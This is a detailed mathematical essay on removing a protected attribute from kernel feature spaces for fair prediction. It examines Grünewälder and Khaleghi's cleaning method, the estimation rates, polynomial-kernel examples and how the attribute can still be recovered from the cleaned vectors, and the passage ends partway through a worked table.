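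Grünewälder and Khaleghi write that their constraint makes "all non-linear predictions based on Z" uncorrelated with S. This is true of the predictions that kernel regression produces, which are nonlinear in X and linear in Z, but not of everything one could compute from Z. They are more careful in their abstract, where they say that the relaxed criterion does not guarantee full independence. Some of the values ⟨h, Z⟩ may still be fully independent of S, depending on h and on how X and S are distributed.

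In 2018, Donini, Oneto and colleagues proposed a related method that trains a classifier while keeping the difference between two groups' average scores below a chosen limit. Grünewälder and Khaleghi point out that the cleaned features satisfy this constraint automatically, at least when the averages are exact.

### Estimating the averages

In practice the averages are unknown, so an organisation has to estimate them from people whose X and S it has on record. If S has a few possible values, the estimate of E[φ(X) | S] for each value is the average feature vector of the people with that value. If S is continuous, Grünewälder and Khaleghi divide its range into cells and average within each cell. For age, the cells could be five-year bands.

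The guarantee is weaker when the averages are estimated, because the average of ⟨h, Z⟩ among new people can still vary with S by up to ‖h‖ times the errors in the average vectors. When the cells are wide, some of this error remains however many people are in the data. For example, subtracting one average from everybody aged 30 to 34 leaves any difference between 30-year-olds and 34-year-olds in place.

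For an attribute with finitely many values, Grünewälder and Khaleghi prove that the error in the conditional mean shrinks at the rate n^(−1/2), where n is the number of people used to estimate it. Halving the error takes four times as many people. For an attribute made up of d continuous numbers, the rate is

n^(−1/(2(d+1))).

With d = 1 this is n^(−1/4), and halving the bound takes 16 times as many people. With d = 2, for instance when age and income are both protected, it takes 64 times as many. The result holds if every part of the attribute's range has enough people and the average feature vector does not change too abruptly with S. Both rates also depend on a technical condition on the feature space, which finite-dimensional spaces generally satisfy.

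The slower rate comes from a trade-off over cell size. If each side of the range is divided into ℓ cells, treating everyone in a cell alike causes an error proportional to 1/ℓ. A larger ℓ reduces this error but leaves fewer people in each of the ℓ^d cells, and Grünewälder and Khaleghi bound the resulting sampling error by a multiple of ℓ^d × n^(−1/2). The two errors balance when ℓ is about n^(1/(2(d+1))), which is about 10 cells for one continuous attribute and 10,000 people, up to a constant factor.

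The bound is conservative. A cell contains about n/ℓ^d people, and the error of an average normally shrinks with the square root of the number of people in it, so the typical sampling error for a bounded kernel is √(ℓ^d/n). Balancing this against 1/ℓ gives a rate of n^(−1/(d+2)), or n^(−1/3) for one continuous attribute. Halving the error would then take 8 times as many people instead of the 16 times that the bound implies.

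### The cleaned kernel matrix

The kernel trick works for Z too, so there is no need to compute Z explicitly. Grünewälder and Khaleghi replace the *kernel matrix*, the table of k(x, y) for every pair of people in the training data, with a table of inner products of the cleaned vectors, which they call the oblivious kernel matrix. They split the data in half, estimate the averages on one half, and compute the matrix for the other.

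Each entry of the new matrix is a combination of averages of k. The calculation is shortest if we leave out the constant E[φ(X)]. The inner product for persons i and j is then

k(xᵢ, xⱼ) − (average of k(xᵢ, ·) over j's group) − (average of k(·, xⱼ) over i's group) + (average of k over all pairs with one member from each of the two groups).

For the applicant with 3 years in group 0 and the applicant with 6 years in group 1, the original kernel value is (1 + 18)² = 361, and the formula gives 361 − 382 − 577 + 616 = 18. The first applicant's feature vector differs from group 0's average by (0, 0, −6), and the second's differs from group 1's average by (0, √2, −3). The inner product of these differences is also 18.

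Adding the constant back brings in five more averages, which raise the entry to 545. The pseudocode in the published paper has a sign error at this step. It subtracts the average of k between each person and everybody, although the derivation in the same appendix correctly adds it. With the printed signs, the squared length of the first applicant's vector would be −598 instead of the correct 474, and a squared length can't be negative.

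The computation needed for the matrix grows with n², as it does for an ordinary kernel matrix. It is also a valid kernel matrix, so an existing learning method can use it unchanged. In kernel ridge regression, for example, the trained predictor is a weighted sum of the training vectors Zᵢ and is therefore a direction in the feature space. Its scores then have the same average at every value of S, up to estimation error.

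Grünewälder and Khaleghi also consider training on the original φ(X) and cleaning only the features of new people. The trained predictor is still a direction in feature space, so the same guarantee holds. They conjecture that this variant suits cases where S influences the outcome only through X. If S also affects the outcome directly, they expect training on cleaned features to predict better.

### New people and their S

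As with height, cleaning a new person's features requires that person's S. In the example, two applicants with no experience have identical original features, but their cleaned scores are −3 and 3 because they belong to different groups. This would very likely count as disparate treatment.

The cleaning formula also needs the sensitive attribute of every incoming person, which exposes that attribute to attack and leakage. Xu and Strohmer raise the same objection to methods that correct a model's outputs group by group.

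Ordinary LEACE avoids this problem because it does not need a new person's S, and it can be applied to φ(X) at least when the feature vectors are short enough to write down. But it changes the features more. For the six applicants, the mean squared change is about 505, compared with 146 under the cleaning formula. The two applicants with no experience now receive the same vector. However, the cleaned x and x² together carry only one number's worth of information about each person, because LEACE has removed one of the two dimensions in which the applicants differed.

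## Which functions of the cleaned features are independent under linear and polynomial kernels?

Cleaning in the feature space makes every direction mean-independent of S and can make some directions fully independent. Grünewälder and Khaleghi give an example of a feature space that contains both fully independent directions and directions that are only mean-independent. They identify which are which but don't calculate how much dependence remains. The conditional variances below and the results for other kernels and higher degrees are not in their paper.

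### A jointly normal feature and attribute

Let S be age and X be years of work experience, both rescaled to have average 0 and standard deviation 1. Suppose that they are jointly normal with correlation ρ. Bertsekas and Tsitsiklis (2002), in *The Bivariate Normal Distribution*, build such pairs out of two independent normal variables, and we can do the same by writing

X = ρS + √(1 − ρ²) N,

where N is standard normal and independent of S. The term ρS is the experience one would expect of somebody that age. The other term is the person's own deviation from it, which might come from a career break or an early start. The variance of X is ρ² + (1 − ρ²) = 1 and its covariance with S is ρ, as required. The numerical examples use ρ = 0.8.

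Under the linear kernel, φ(X) = X. The conditional mean E[X | S] is ρS and the overall average is 0, so the cleaned feature is

R = X − ρS = √(1 − ρ²) N.

R is a multiple of N, so it is independent of S for every value of ρ, though only trivially when ρ is 1 or −1, because R is then a constant. At ρ = 0.99, age accounts for 98% of the variance of experience. Subtracting the conditional mean still removes all dependence on age, but it leaves R with a standard deviation of only 0.14.

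Grünewälder and Khaleghi get the same result by noting that R is normal and has zero covariance with S. They describe X and S only as standard normal variables with a given covariance, but the argument requires them to be *jointly* normal. *A Rant About Uncorrelated Normal Random Variables* discusses the coin-toss pair from earlier, in which X is S or −S with equal probability. Each variable is standard normal, but the two are not jointly normal. Cleaning leaves X unchanged, so |X| still equals |S|.

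### Cleaning the square

Now take the quadratic kernel (1 + xy)², whose feature space contains the function x². Since X = ρS + R,

X² = ρ²S² + 2ρSR + R².

Given S, the middle term averages zero and R² averages 1 − ρ², so E[X² | S] = ρ²S² + 1 − ρ². The overall average of X² is 1. Subtracting the first and adding the second gives the cleaned square:

X² − ρ²S² + ρ² = 2ρSR + R² + ρ².

The cleaning formula guarantees that the cleaned feature averages 1 at every age, but the feature still depends on S through the term 2ρSR. Cleaning removed ρ²S², but it can't remove 2ρSR, because that term already averages zero at every age.

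The effect of this term is on the spread. Given S = s, the cleaned square is 2ρs times R, plus R², plus a constant. R and R² are uncorrelated because R is symmetric about zero, so their variances add. The variance of R is 1 − ρ² and that of R² is 2(1 − ρ²)², which gives

Var(cleaned square | S = s) = 2(1 − ρ²)² + 4ρ²(1 − ρ²)s².

For ρ = 0.8 the values are as follows.

| Age s, in standard deviations from average | Average | Variance | Standard deviation | Lowest possible value |
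|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.26 | 0.51 | 0.64 |
| 1 | 1 | 1.18 | 1.09 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 3.95 | 1.99 | −1.92 |

The last column follows from X² never being negative, which means the cleaned square is never below ρ² − ρ²s². Anyone whose cleaned square is negative must therefore be more than one standard deviation from the average age. Among people at s = 2, about 36% have a negative value.

The cleaned square has the same distribution at s and −s, so on its own it indicates how far someone is from the average age but not whether they are old or young. Its average is the same at every age, so its correlation with S² is zero. A correlation can detect the dependence only after the cleaned square is transformed again. With ρ = 0.8, the squared deviation of the cleaned square from 1 has a correlation of about 0.34 with S².

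### Every direction of the quadratic kernel

A general direction of this kernel is the function h(x) = c + ax + bx². The constant c has no effect on dependence, so we can drop it. Cleaning ax gives aR, and adding b times the cleaned square gives

⟨h, Z⟩ = (a + 2bρS)R + bR² + bρ².

By the same calculation as before,

Var(⟨h, Z⟩ | S = s) = (1 − ρ²)(a + 2bρs)² + 2b²(1 − ρ²)².

When b = 0, the variance is a²(1 − ρ²) at every age, and the direction is fully independent because it is a multiple of R. When b is not zero and |ρ| lies strictly between 0 and 1, the formula contains s² with the positive coefficient 4b²ρ²(1 − ρ²). The variance then changes with age whatever a is, so every direction with a quadratic term is dependent.

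This is because a + 2bρs is the slope of h at ρs, the average experience of people aged s. If two people of the same age differ slightly in experience, their scores differ by roughly the slope times that difference. A straight line has the same slope everywhere, so it scales everyone's deviation R equally, but a parabola's slope varies, so how much it scales R depends on the person's age.

Even slight curvature has a visible effect. Suppose an employer uses h(x) = x − 0.1x², which rewards experience a little less as it accumulates. With ρ = 0.8, the variance of the cleaned score is 0.63 for young applicants (s = −2) and 0.17 for old applicants (s = 2), almost a fourfold difference, although both groups have the same average. The variance of this score therefore distinguishes the old from the young, which the square alone did not.

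The independent directions form a plane, b = 0, in the three-dimensional feature space. A predictor trained on real data will almost never lie exactly on that plane, but it may lie close to it, and then the dependence is small.

### Weak and perfect correlation

If ρ = 0, experience is already independent of age, so cleaning changes nothing and every direction is independent. If |ρ| = 1, S determines X and R is zero. Every cleaned direction is then a constant, so it is independent of S but useless. Grünewälder and Khaleghi mention this case for the linear kernel, where the cleaned feature is zero and no longer approximates X.

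What happens in between depends on how one measures dependence. The coefficient of s² in the variance of the cleaned square, 4ρ²(1 − ρ²), is largest at ρ² = ½, or |ρ| ≈ 0.71, and shrinks towards zero as |ρ| approaches 1. That might suggest that very strong correlation is harmless. But the cleaned square as a whole is shrinking too, and anybody can undo that by multiplying it by a constant. A fairer measure is the ratio of the variance at s to the variance at 0:

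1 + 2ρ²s² / (1 − ρ²).

At s = 1 this ratio is 1.02 for ρ = 0.1, about 4.6 for ρ = 0.8 and about 99 for ρ = 0.99. So the more strongly the original feature depends on the attribute, the more sharply the relative spread of the cleaned square varies with the attribute, until the cleaned square becomes constant.

### Three kernels compared

The formula for a cleaned direction does not depend on which other directions the kernel includes. Moving from the linear to the quadratic kernel leaves the cleaned version of x exactly as it was, and fully independent. What changes is the list of functions that a learning method can use. For |ρ| strictly between 0 and 1:

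| Kernel | Functions in the feature space | Independent of S after cleaning |
|---|---|---|
| xy | ax | All of them |
| (1 + xy)² | c + ax + bx² | Only c + ax |
| (xy)² | bx² | Only the zero function |

The kernel (xy)² lacks the added 1 in (1 + xy)², so its feature map is φ(x) = x², with no linear or constant entry. Grünewälder and Khaleghi write that a second-order polynomial kernel has directions of both kinds. For a single feature, this is true of (1 + xy)² but not of (xy)², which is also second-order but has x² as its only direction.

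The comparison also rules out the number of dimensions as an explanation. The feature spaces of xy and (xy)² are both one-dimensional, but the only nonzero direction, up to scale, becomes independent after cleaning in one of them and not in the other.

### Higher degrees

The kernel (1 + xy)ᵈ contains all polynomials of degree up to d. No combination of terms gives a cubic or quartic a constant conditional variance.

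The proof uses an inequality that Afendras and Papadatos (2011), in *Strengthened Chernoff-type variance bounds*, attribute to Cacoullos. For a standard normal N and a smooth function g,

Var g(N) ≥ (E[g′(N)])²,

where g′ is the slope of g, and the two sides are equal only if g is linear. At age s, experience is ρs + √(1 − ρ²) N. Applying the inequality to h at this value gives

Var(h(X) | S = s) ≥ (1 − ρ²)(E[h′(X) | S = s])².

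Cleaning shifts everyone of the same age equally, so the left side is also the conditional variance of ⟨h, Z⟩. Now let h have degree d, at least 2, with leading coefficient c. Its slope h′ is a polynomial of degree d − 1, so the average slope at age s is a polynomial in s of the same degree, with leading coefficient dcρ^(d−1), which is nonzero unless ρ is zero. A polynomial of degree 1 or more grows without bound, so the conditional variance does too. The conditional variance therefore changes with age, which means the direction cannot be independent of age.

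For exact values, Afendras and Papadatos give an expansion of the variance in terms of successive derivatives. For a normal variable with variance 1 − ρ² it becomes

Var(h(X) | S = s) = Σ (1 − ρ²)ᵏ (E[h⁽ᵏ⁾(X) | S = s])² / k!,

where h⁽ᵏ⁾ is the k-th derivative and the sum runs from k = 1 to the degree of h. For ax + bx², the terms for k = 1 and k = 2 are the two parts of the earlier formula. For x³ with ρ = 0.8, the sum is 0.70 at s = 0, 5.0 at s = 1 and 33.9 at s = 2. The cleaned cube therefore has about 48 times as much variance two standard deviations from the average age as at the average age, compared with 15 times for the cleaned square.

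Raising the kernel's degree adds functions whose averages are guaranteed to be equal, but under joint normality it never adds one that is fully independent of the protected attribute.

### When is a direction independent?

The normal example is an instance of a general rule, which holds for any distribution of X and S and any kernel. The cleaned value ⟨h, Z⟩ is independent of S exactly when

h(X) = m(S) + ε,

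where m is some function and ε is noise that is independent of S.

For the proof, first suppose that h(X) has this form. Then E[h(X) | S] = m(S) + E[ε], so the cleaning formula gives ⟨h, Z⟩ = ε − E[ε] + E[h(X)]. This is independent of S because ε is and the other two terms are constants. Conversely, suppose that ⟨h, Z⟩ is independent of S. By the cleaning formula, h(X) is ⟨h, Z⟩ plus E[h(X) | S] − E[h(X)], which depends only on S. Taking this difference as m(S) and ⟨h, Z⟩ as ε gives the required form.

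This means that only the position of h(X)'s distribution may change with S, not its shape or spread. In the normal example, x meets this condition, with m(S) = ρS and ε = R. But x² does not, because its expansion contains the term 2ρSR, which is neither a function of S alone nor independent of S.

This condition also appears in *causal discovery*, a field that tries to infer from data which variables influence which. Ni (2026), in *Causal Discovery beyond Conditional Independence*, reviews methods based on the *additive-noise model*, in which an effect equals a function of its cause plus independent noise. Such a model usually fits in only one direction, so the fit can reveal which variable is the cause. The algorithm in *Causal Discovery with Continuous Additive Noise Models* (2013) repeatedly regresses each variable on the others and measures how strongly the residuals, the parts the regression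 does not predict, depend on the predictors.

Up to a constant, ⟨h, Z⟩ is the residual from predicting h(X) with S. An organisation that wants to know whether a particular score is fully clean can therefore compute the cleaned score and test it for independence from S. Testing for correlation would be pointless because, as Ni points out, least-squares residuals are uncorrelated with the predictor whether or not the model is right.

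### When the linear direction fails too

Without joint normality, cleaned features can still depend on the protected attribute, even under the linear kernel. Suppose the feature influences the attribute but not the reverse, as when someone's past work contributes to a disability. Let X measure past physical strain and E all other influences, with X and E independent and uniform on [−1, 1], and let S = X + E.

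X and E contribute equally to S, so E[X | S] = S/2 and the cleaned feature is

X − S/2 = (X − E)/2.

Given S = s, the cleaned feature is uniformly distributed between −(1 − |s|/2) and 1 − |s|/2. It ranges from −1 to 1 at s = 0 and from −0.5 to 0.5 at s = 1, and it is always 0 at s = 2. So someone with a cleaned value of 0.9 must have an S between −0.2 and 0.2.

If S and E were the independent uniform variables instead, and X = S + E, the cleaned feature would be E, which is fully independent of S. Both versions are linear with uniform noise, but in this one S and the cleaned feature share no independent variable. Ni explains the general pattern with the Darmois–Skitovich theorem. If two weighted sums of independent variables are independent of each other, every variable that appears in both sums must be normal. In the disability example, X and E are not normal and both appear in S and in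 the cleaned feature, so S and the cleaned feature are dependent.

The linear direction can also fail for distributions that closely resemble the normal. *Elliptical* distributions, whose contours of equal density are ellipses, include the jointly normal distribution. *Causal discovery under mean independence and linearity* (2026) proves that the residual Y − βX is mean-independent of X exactly when E[Y | X] = βX. It notes that elliptical distributions have such linear conditional means, but that in this family only normal variables can be independent of each other.

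Suppose we mix the original pair of age and experience, half and half, with a second population in which both variables have three times the spread. The conditional mean of X is ρS in both populations, so it is also ρS in the mixture, and the cleaned feature is still X − ρS. But a person with an extreme S probably comes from the second population, so the variance of the cleaned feature depends on S. At s = 0, the chance that a person comes from the second population is one in four, and the variance is 3(1 − ρ²). At s = 3, the chance is about 95%, and the variance is about 8.6(1 − ρ²).

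### An attribute with two values

For a two-valued attribute, the criterion requires only that h(X) has the same shape and spread in both groups, which is easier to meet. Suppose, contrary to the survey figures, that men's and women's heights were normal with exactly the same standard deviation, around averages of 175.1 and 161.2 cm. The linear direction would then be independent after cleaning, as before. So would the parabola

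h(x) = (x − 168.15)²,

which is centred halfway between the two averages. A man's deviation from the centre is 6.95 plus his deviation from the men's average, and a woman's is −6.95 plus her deviation from the women's average. Because the normal distribution is symmetric, the squares have identical distributions, even before cleaning. In terms of slopes, h is equally steep at both averages, though in opposite directions.

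Adding two independent directions does not always give another one, however. The plain square is

x² = (x − 168.15)² + 336.3x − 168.15²,

which is a sum of an independent parabola, an independent line and a constant. It is not independent after cleaning. Its slope is 350.2 at the men's average and 322.4 at the women's, so men's cleaned squares have about 9% more spread than women's even though the heights themselves have equal spread.

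The exception disappears when there are three groups with different averages. If the groups are again normal with equal spread, the slope of h would need to have the same absolute value at all three averages. But the slope of a parabola changes linearly, so it can have a given absolute value at no more than two points.

### Several features

With more than one feature, the quadratic kernel includes products of features, and a product can depend on the attribute even if one of its factors is independent of it. Let X₁ be a standard normal test score that is independent of both age and experience, and let X₂ be experience, still with ρ = 0.8. The product X₁X₂ averages zero at every age, so cleaning leaves it unchanged. But its variance at age s is E[X₂² | S = s] = 0.64s² + 0.36, which is 0.36 at s = 0, 1.00 at s = 1 and 2.92 at s = 2. A model that multiplies the two, for example because experience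 counts for more in applicants with high test scores, therefore uses a feature that still depends on age.

With several features, some nonlinear functions are also fully independent of S. Suppose X₁ and X₂ are jointly normal with S and each has a correlation of 0.8 with it. The difference X₁ − X₂ then contains no S, so its square is also independent of S. In general, a quadratic function of jointly normal features is independent of S after cleaning exactly when all the terms that multiply S by noise cancel. With a single feature and 0 < |ρ| < 1, these terms cancel only if the function has no squared term.

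### Cleaning first and squaring afterwards

The order of cleaning and squaring matters. Cleaning the square of X gives 2ρSR + R² + ρ², which depends on S. If X is cleaned first, the result is R, which is independent of S, so R² and every other function of R are too. A learning method could then safely apply the quadratic kernel, or any other, to R. If X and S are jointly normal, cleaning under the linear kernel first therefore allows curved rules with full independence.

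The drawback is that R² is further from X². Adding ρ² to it makes the averages match, and then the mean squared distance from X² is

2ρ⁴ + 4ρ²(1 − ρ²),

or about 1.74 for ρ = 0.8. The cleaned square is at a distance of 2ρ⁴, or about 0.82. The extra 4ρ²(1 − ρ²) is the mean square of the term 2ρSR, the part of X² that still depends on age through its spread. It is also what Pythagoras' theorem predicts, since R² + ρ² is one of the competitors that the cleaned square beats. (It need not be the closest of all the fully independent alternatives.)

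Without joint normality, or at least additive noise, the square of a cleaned feature can still depend on S. Even its average can differ between groups, as it did in the example with six applicants. Cleaning under the quadratic kernel equalises the groups' averages of linear and quadratic functions of the feature, for any distribution with finite fourth moments. Cleaning first and squaring afterwards gives full independence, but only when X equals a function of S plus independent noise. The better choice depends on how far one trusts that assumption, which one can test by checking whether R is independent of S.

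### The square and the sine in two scatter plots

Grünewälder and Khaleghi illustrate their method with scatter plots of h(X) against S, before and after cleaning, for two cases in which X = S + U and U is independent of S. In both cases the linear direction is independent of S after cleaning, because what remains of X is U plus a constant. They plot two nonlinear directions, the square and the sine, but do not calculate the spread in either plot. Both spreads have exact formulas.

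For the square, S is uniform on [0, 1] and U on [−1/2, 1/2]. Expanding X² = S² + 2SU + U² as before, and using the fact that U has variance 1/12 and U² has variance 1/180, we get

Var(⟨h, Z⟩ | S = s) = s²/3 + 1/180.

The conditional standard deviation rises nearly eightfold, from 0.07 at s = 0 to 0.58 at s = 1. Grünewälder and Khaleghi describe the dependence as "much smaller" after cleaning, which is fair for the trend in the averages, since S accounted for 43% of the variance of X² before cleaning and none after. But the cleaned points form a wedge that widens as s increases. The cleaned square minus its overall average is at most s + 1/6, so a person with a centred value of 0.9 must have an S of at least 0.73.

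For the sine, S is uniform on [0, 2π] and U on [0, π/2]. At S = s, sin(X) averages (2/π)(sin s + cos s) and its square averages 1/2 + sin(2s)/π. Subtracting the square of the first from the second gives

Var(⟨h, Z⟩ | S = s) = 1/2 − 4/π² − (4/π² − 1/π) sin 2s,

or about 0.095 − 0.087 sin 2s. The standard deviation runs from 0.09 at s = π/4 to 0.43 at s = 3π/4, and repeats the cycle in the second half of the range. The slope of the function again explains the pattern. When s = π/4, X lies between π/4 and 3π/4, around the top of the sine curve, where it is nearly flat. When s = 3π/4, X lies between 3π/4 and 5π/4, where the curve falls most steeply.

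Grünewälder and Khaleghi write that the dependence seems even lower for the sine than for the square, and that any remaining dependence is hard to verify by eye. They are right about the comparison by one measure, since the largest standard deviation is about 4.8 times the smallest for the sine and 7.8 times for the square. Cleaning also removed a much stronger trend from the sine, since S had accounted for 81% of the variance of sin(X). The spread rises and falls twice across the plot, which is probably harder to notice than a wedge. But the difference in spread is still large, with the variance at s = 3π/4 being 23 times the variance at s = π/4. A cleaned value above 0.37 rules out every s between 0 and π/2, a quarter of the attribute's range.

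## Can the attribute be recovered from all the cleaned features together?

Under the quadratic kernel, some cleaned directions are independent of age, and others have a spread that varies with age. But an organisation that cleans its data in the feature space has the whole vector Z, and anyone who receives Z can combine its entries. In the normal example, two entries are enough to calculate a person's exact age.

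### Solving for S

As before, X is experience and S is age, both standardised and jointly normal, with 0 < |ρ| < 1. Apart from a constant and a factor of √2, the cleaned vector consists of

R = X − ρS and Q = X² − ρ²S² + ρ².

The earlier expansion of the cleaned square was

Q = R² + 2ρSR + ρ²,

and we can solve this for S:

S = (Q − ρ² − R²) / (2ρR).

The formula fails only when R = 0, which has probability zero because R is normal with a positive variance. So Z determines S with probability one.

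Take ρ = 0.6 and a person with X = 1.4 and S = 1.5. Then R = 1.4 − 0.9 = 0.5 and Q = 1.96 − 0.81 + 0.36 = 1.51. Someone who sees only these two numbers calculates

(1.51 − 0.36 − 0.25) / (2 × 0.6 × 0.5) = 0.90 / 0.60 = 1.5.

R is the difference between X and ρS, and Q − ρ² is the difference between their squares. Dividing Q − ρ² by R therefore gives the sum of X and ρS, and the sum and difference together determine both values. Here the sum is 1.15 / 0.5 = 2.3 and the difference is 0.5, so X is 1.4 and ρS is 0.9. Z thus reveals the original experience as well as the attribute, so cleaning has hidden nothing.

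Cleaning under the quadratic kernel has even made age easier to recover. From uncleaned experience, the best guess of this person's age is 0.6 × 1.4 = 0.84, and such guesses have a typical error of 0.8. After cleaning, the error is zero, because the cleaning formula uses S and the cleaned vector retains enough information for anyone to calculate S exactly. The linear kernel has one function fewer, and under it the cleaned vector is R alone, which is independent of age.

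Even if the organisation rounds R and Q to two decimal places, the recovered age in the example is within about 0.03 of the true value. Rounding matters most when R is close to zero, but only about 5% of people have an R between −0.05 and 0.05. The calculation also works without any records of S. The variance of R is 1 − ρ², so someone who knows how the organisation prepared the data can work out ρ up to its sign, and the wrong sign would only swap old and young.

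### Shifted curves

The leak does not depend on joint normality, which just makes the algebra easier. With the quadratic kernel, the feature vectors of possible inputs lie on a parabola, and cleaning shifts each group's parabola. If the shifts differ, the two groups' vectors lie on different curves.

The six job applicants show how to tell the curves apart. Cleaning added 1 to x and 12 to x² in group 0, and subtracted the same amounts in group 1. Suppose a person's cleaned pair is (7, 48). If they were in group 1, their original pair would be (8, 60), which is impossible because the square of 8 is 64. If they were in group 0, it would be (6, 36), which fits, so they must be in group 0.

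This test can fail only where the two shifted parabolas cross. Their equations are

z₂ = (z₁ − 1)² + 12 for group 0 and z₂ = (z₁ + 1)² − 12 for group 1.

Setting the right-hand sides equal cancels the z₁² terms and leaves a linear equation whose only solution is z₁ = 6. The curves cross at (6, 37), where an applicant from group 0 with 5 years of experience would have the same cleaned features as an applicant from group 1 with 7 years. Nobody in the example has either amount of experience. In general, two shifted copies of the parabola share at most one point unless the shifts are identical, and the same is true of the quadratic kernel's curved surface when there are several features.

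When two groups have the same average but different spreads, the curves never meet. In the earlier example, with standard deviations of 1 in group 0 and 2 in group 1, the best guess of a person's group was right 66% of the time. Cleaning leaves x unchanged, adds 1.5 to x² in group 0 and subtracts 1.5 from it in group 1. Subtracting the square of the first entry from the second now reveals each person's group, because the result is 1.5 for everyone in group 0 and −1.5 for everyone in group 1.

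The linear kernel behaves differently because its feature vectors fill a straight line. Shifting a line along itself gives the same line, so any position on it is possible for either group, though it may be more common in one of them. That is why cleaned height could be independent of sex if men's and women's heights were normal with equal spread. Adding the cleaned square would make it possible to recover the sex of everyone except people of exactly average height for their sex. For example, a man of 180.1 cm and a woman of 166.2 cm have the same cleaned height, 173.15, but his cleaned square is about 30,099 and hers is about 29,960.

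Even with the linear kernel, the cleaned features can reveal the protected attribute if the inputs don't take every value on the real line. Suppose a clinic records heights in whole centimetres, then subtracts 6.95 from the men's and adds 6.95 to the women's. The decimals now reveal each patient's sex, because every man's cleaned height ends in .05 and every woman's in .95.

### Richer kernels

A richer kernel equalises the averages of more functions, but it makes the attribute easier to recover from the whole vector. The Gaussian kernel, exp(−(x − y)²/2), scores two inputs as similar when they are close together. It is *strictly positive definite*, meaning that no input's feature vector is a weighted sum of finitely many others. Suppose that two shifted copies of its curve shared two points. Then φ(x) − φ(y) and φ(x′) − φ(y′) would both equal the difference between the shifts, for two different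 pairs of inputs, and we could write one feature vector in terms of the others. Strict positive definiteness rules this out, so the copies share at most one point.

It follows that, for the quadratic kernel and every strictly positive definite kernel, the whole cleaned vector Z is independent of S only if X was already independent of S, or if S determines X and cleaning leaves a constant. If two values of S have different shifts, Z can have the same distribution for both only if it always equals the single point the curves share, and then S determines X. If all the shifts are the same, cleaning changes nothing and Z is just φ(X), which is independent of S only if X is.

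Estimating the averages from data does not prevent recovery. Even two groups with identical distributions have slightly different sample averages, so their cleaned vectors lie on slightly different curves, which a computer that stores fifteen digits can often distinguish.

### Who can use the whole vector?

A single linear rule in the feature space cannot recover S exactly. If it put all of group 0 on one side of a threshold and all of group 1 on the other, the groups' average vectors would also lie on opposite sides, but cleaning has made those averages equal. Grünewälder and Khaleghi intend the features for kernel ridge regression, which applies a linear rule of this kind. It learns a single direction and outputs a single score, so it does not expose the whole vector.

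This limit does not apply to someone who reads all of Z with a nonlinear method, even a simple one. In the normal example, the product RQ averages 2ρ(1 − ρ²)S among people of age S, and with ρ = 0.6 its correlation with age is about 0.30. A second quadratic kernel applied to the cleaned vector includes this product among its features. Akbari and colleagues make the general point that erasing an attribute linearly in a kernel's feature space leaves it exposed to anyone who looks for nonlinear patterns in that space.

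Withholding Z and releasing only the cleaned kernel matrix is no protection. The squared distance between two people's cleaned vectors is

⟨Zᵢ, Zᵢ⟩ − 2⟨Zᵢ, Zⱼ⟩ + ⟨Zⱼ, Zⱼ⟩,

and all three terms are entries of the matrix. A Gaussian kernel or a nearest-neighbour method needs only these distances.

Two linear scores can also be enough to recover age. Suppose an employer ranks applicants by the cleaned version of x − 0.1x² and sets their starting salaries by that of x + 0.2x². Up to constants, the scores are A = R − 0.1Q and B = R + 0.2Q. Then R = (2A + B)/3 and Q = (B − A)/0.3, and age follows from the formula above. Each score has the same average at every age, but an employee who knows both of a colleague's scores could work out the colleague's age.

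This is consistent with the guarantee, because mean-independence is not symmetric. Cleaning ensures that knowing S does not help predict the mean of Z, but Z can still predict S perfectly.

The opposite mismatch is possible too. *On Characterizing the Trade-off in Invariant Representation Learning* (Sadeghi, Dehdashtian and Boddeti, 2021) gives an example in which some of the features are cos(πU/6) plus a little noise and the matching attributes are sin(πU/6), with U standard normal. For any value of such a feature, its attribute is equally likely to be positive or negative, so the best guess under squared error is always zero. But sin² + cos² = 1, so the feature reveals the attribute's size almost exactly. Many methods train an adversary to predict S from the cleaned features and adjust the features until it fails. The paper proves that, under squared error, the adversary does as badly as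 possible exactly when the average of S is the same at every value of the features. The features in the example already meet this condition, so the training would not remove the dependence. An auditor who only regresses S on Z would also miss it.

### Moving back to the curve

The leak exists because Z lies off the curve of possible feature vectors. To fix this, Grünewälder and Khaleghi propose replacing Z with the nearest point on the curve, which is the feature vector φ(W) of some input W. If Z were exactly φ(W), then ⟨h, Z⟩ would equal h(W) for every direction h, and feature-space independence would make h(W) uncorrelated with every function of S. If the kernel is also characteristic, W would have to be fully independent of S. When Z is only near the curve, one would expect W to be nearly independent of S.

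Their Proposition 1 says that a suitable W exists. For each value of Z, one looks for the input x whose feature vector is closest to it, which amounts to minimising

k(x, x) − 2⟨Z, φ(x)⟩.

The second term is a combination of kernel values, so a computer can do the search without the feature vectors. Several inputs may tie for closest, and most of the proof shows that one can break ties so that W is a proper random variable. The proposition assumes a continuous, strictly positive definite kernel and a closed, bounded range of inputs. Moving from Z to φ(W) on the curve at most doubles the distance from φ(X).

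Proposition 2 bounds the dependence that remains. Let d be the root mean squared distance between Z and φ(W). Let A be a set of values of W and B a set of values of S, and write 1_A(W) for the function that is 1 when W is in A and 0 otherwise. Then for every function f in the feature space,

|P(W in A and S in B) − P(W in A) × P(S in B)| ≤ 2‖1_A(W) − f(W)‖ + ‖f‖ d,

where the first norm on the right is a root mean square. The first term measures how badly f approximates the yes-or-no function 1_A. The second grows with the distance to the curve and with the norm of f. One may choose the best f for each A, but there is a tension, because functions in the space of a smooth kernel need a large norm to imitate a sudden jump from 0 to 1.

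The left side is the covariance of two yes-or-no variables, which allows a shorter proof than the published one. Split 1_A(W) into f(W) and the remainder 1_A(W) − f(W). The value ⟨f, Z⟩ has no covariance with 1_B(S), and f(W) differs from it by at most ‖f‖ times the distance between Z and φ(W). A yes-or-no variable has a standard deviation of at most ½. The covariance is therefore at most

½‖1_A(W) − f(W)‖ + ½‖f‖ d.

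This is at most half the published bound. It also resolves a discrepancy in the paper, where the proposition has ‖f‖ d but its proof gives 2‖f‖ d.

### When is the bound informative?

Two yes-or-no variables never have a covariance above ¼, so the published bound is informative only when its right side is below ¼, which requires a small d. Since φ(X) is on the curve, d is at most the root mean squared distance that cleaning moved φ(X). This distance is small if the groups were already similar. If they were very different, d is small only if the cleaned vectors happen to be near the curve.

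An example with a yes-or-no feature meets all the assumptions. Suppose 40% of group 0 and 60% of group 1 have a degree, and the groups are equally large. Let the kernel be 1 when two people give the same answer and 0 when they don't, so the feature vectors are (1, 0) for no degree and (0, 1) for a degree.

| Group | Degree | Feature vector | Cleaned vector | Nearest feature vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
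| 0 | No | (1, 0) | (0.9, 0.1) | (1, 0) |
| 0 | Yes | (0, 1) | (−0.1, 1.1) | (0, 1) |
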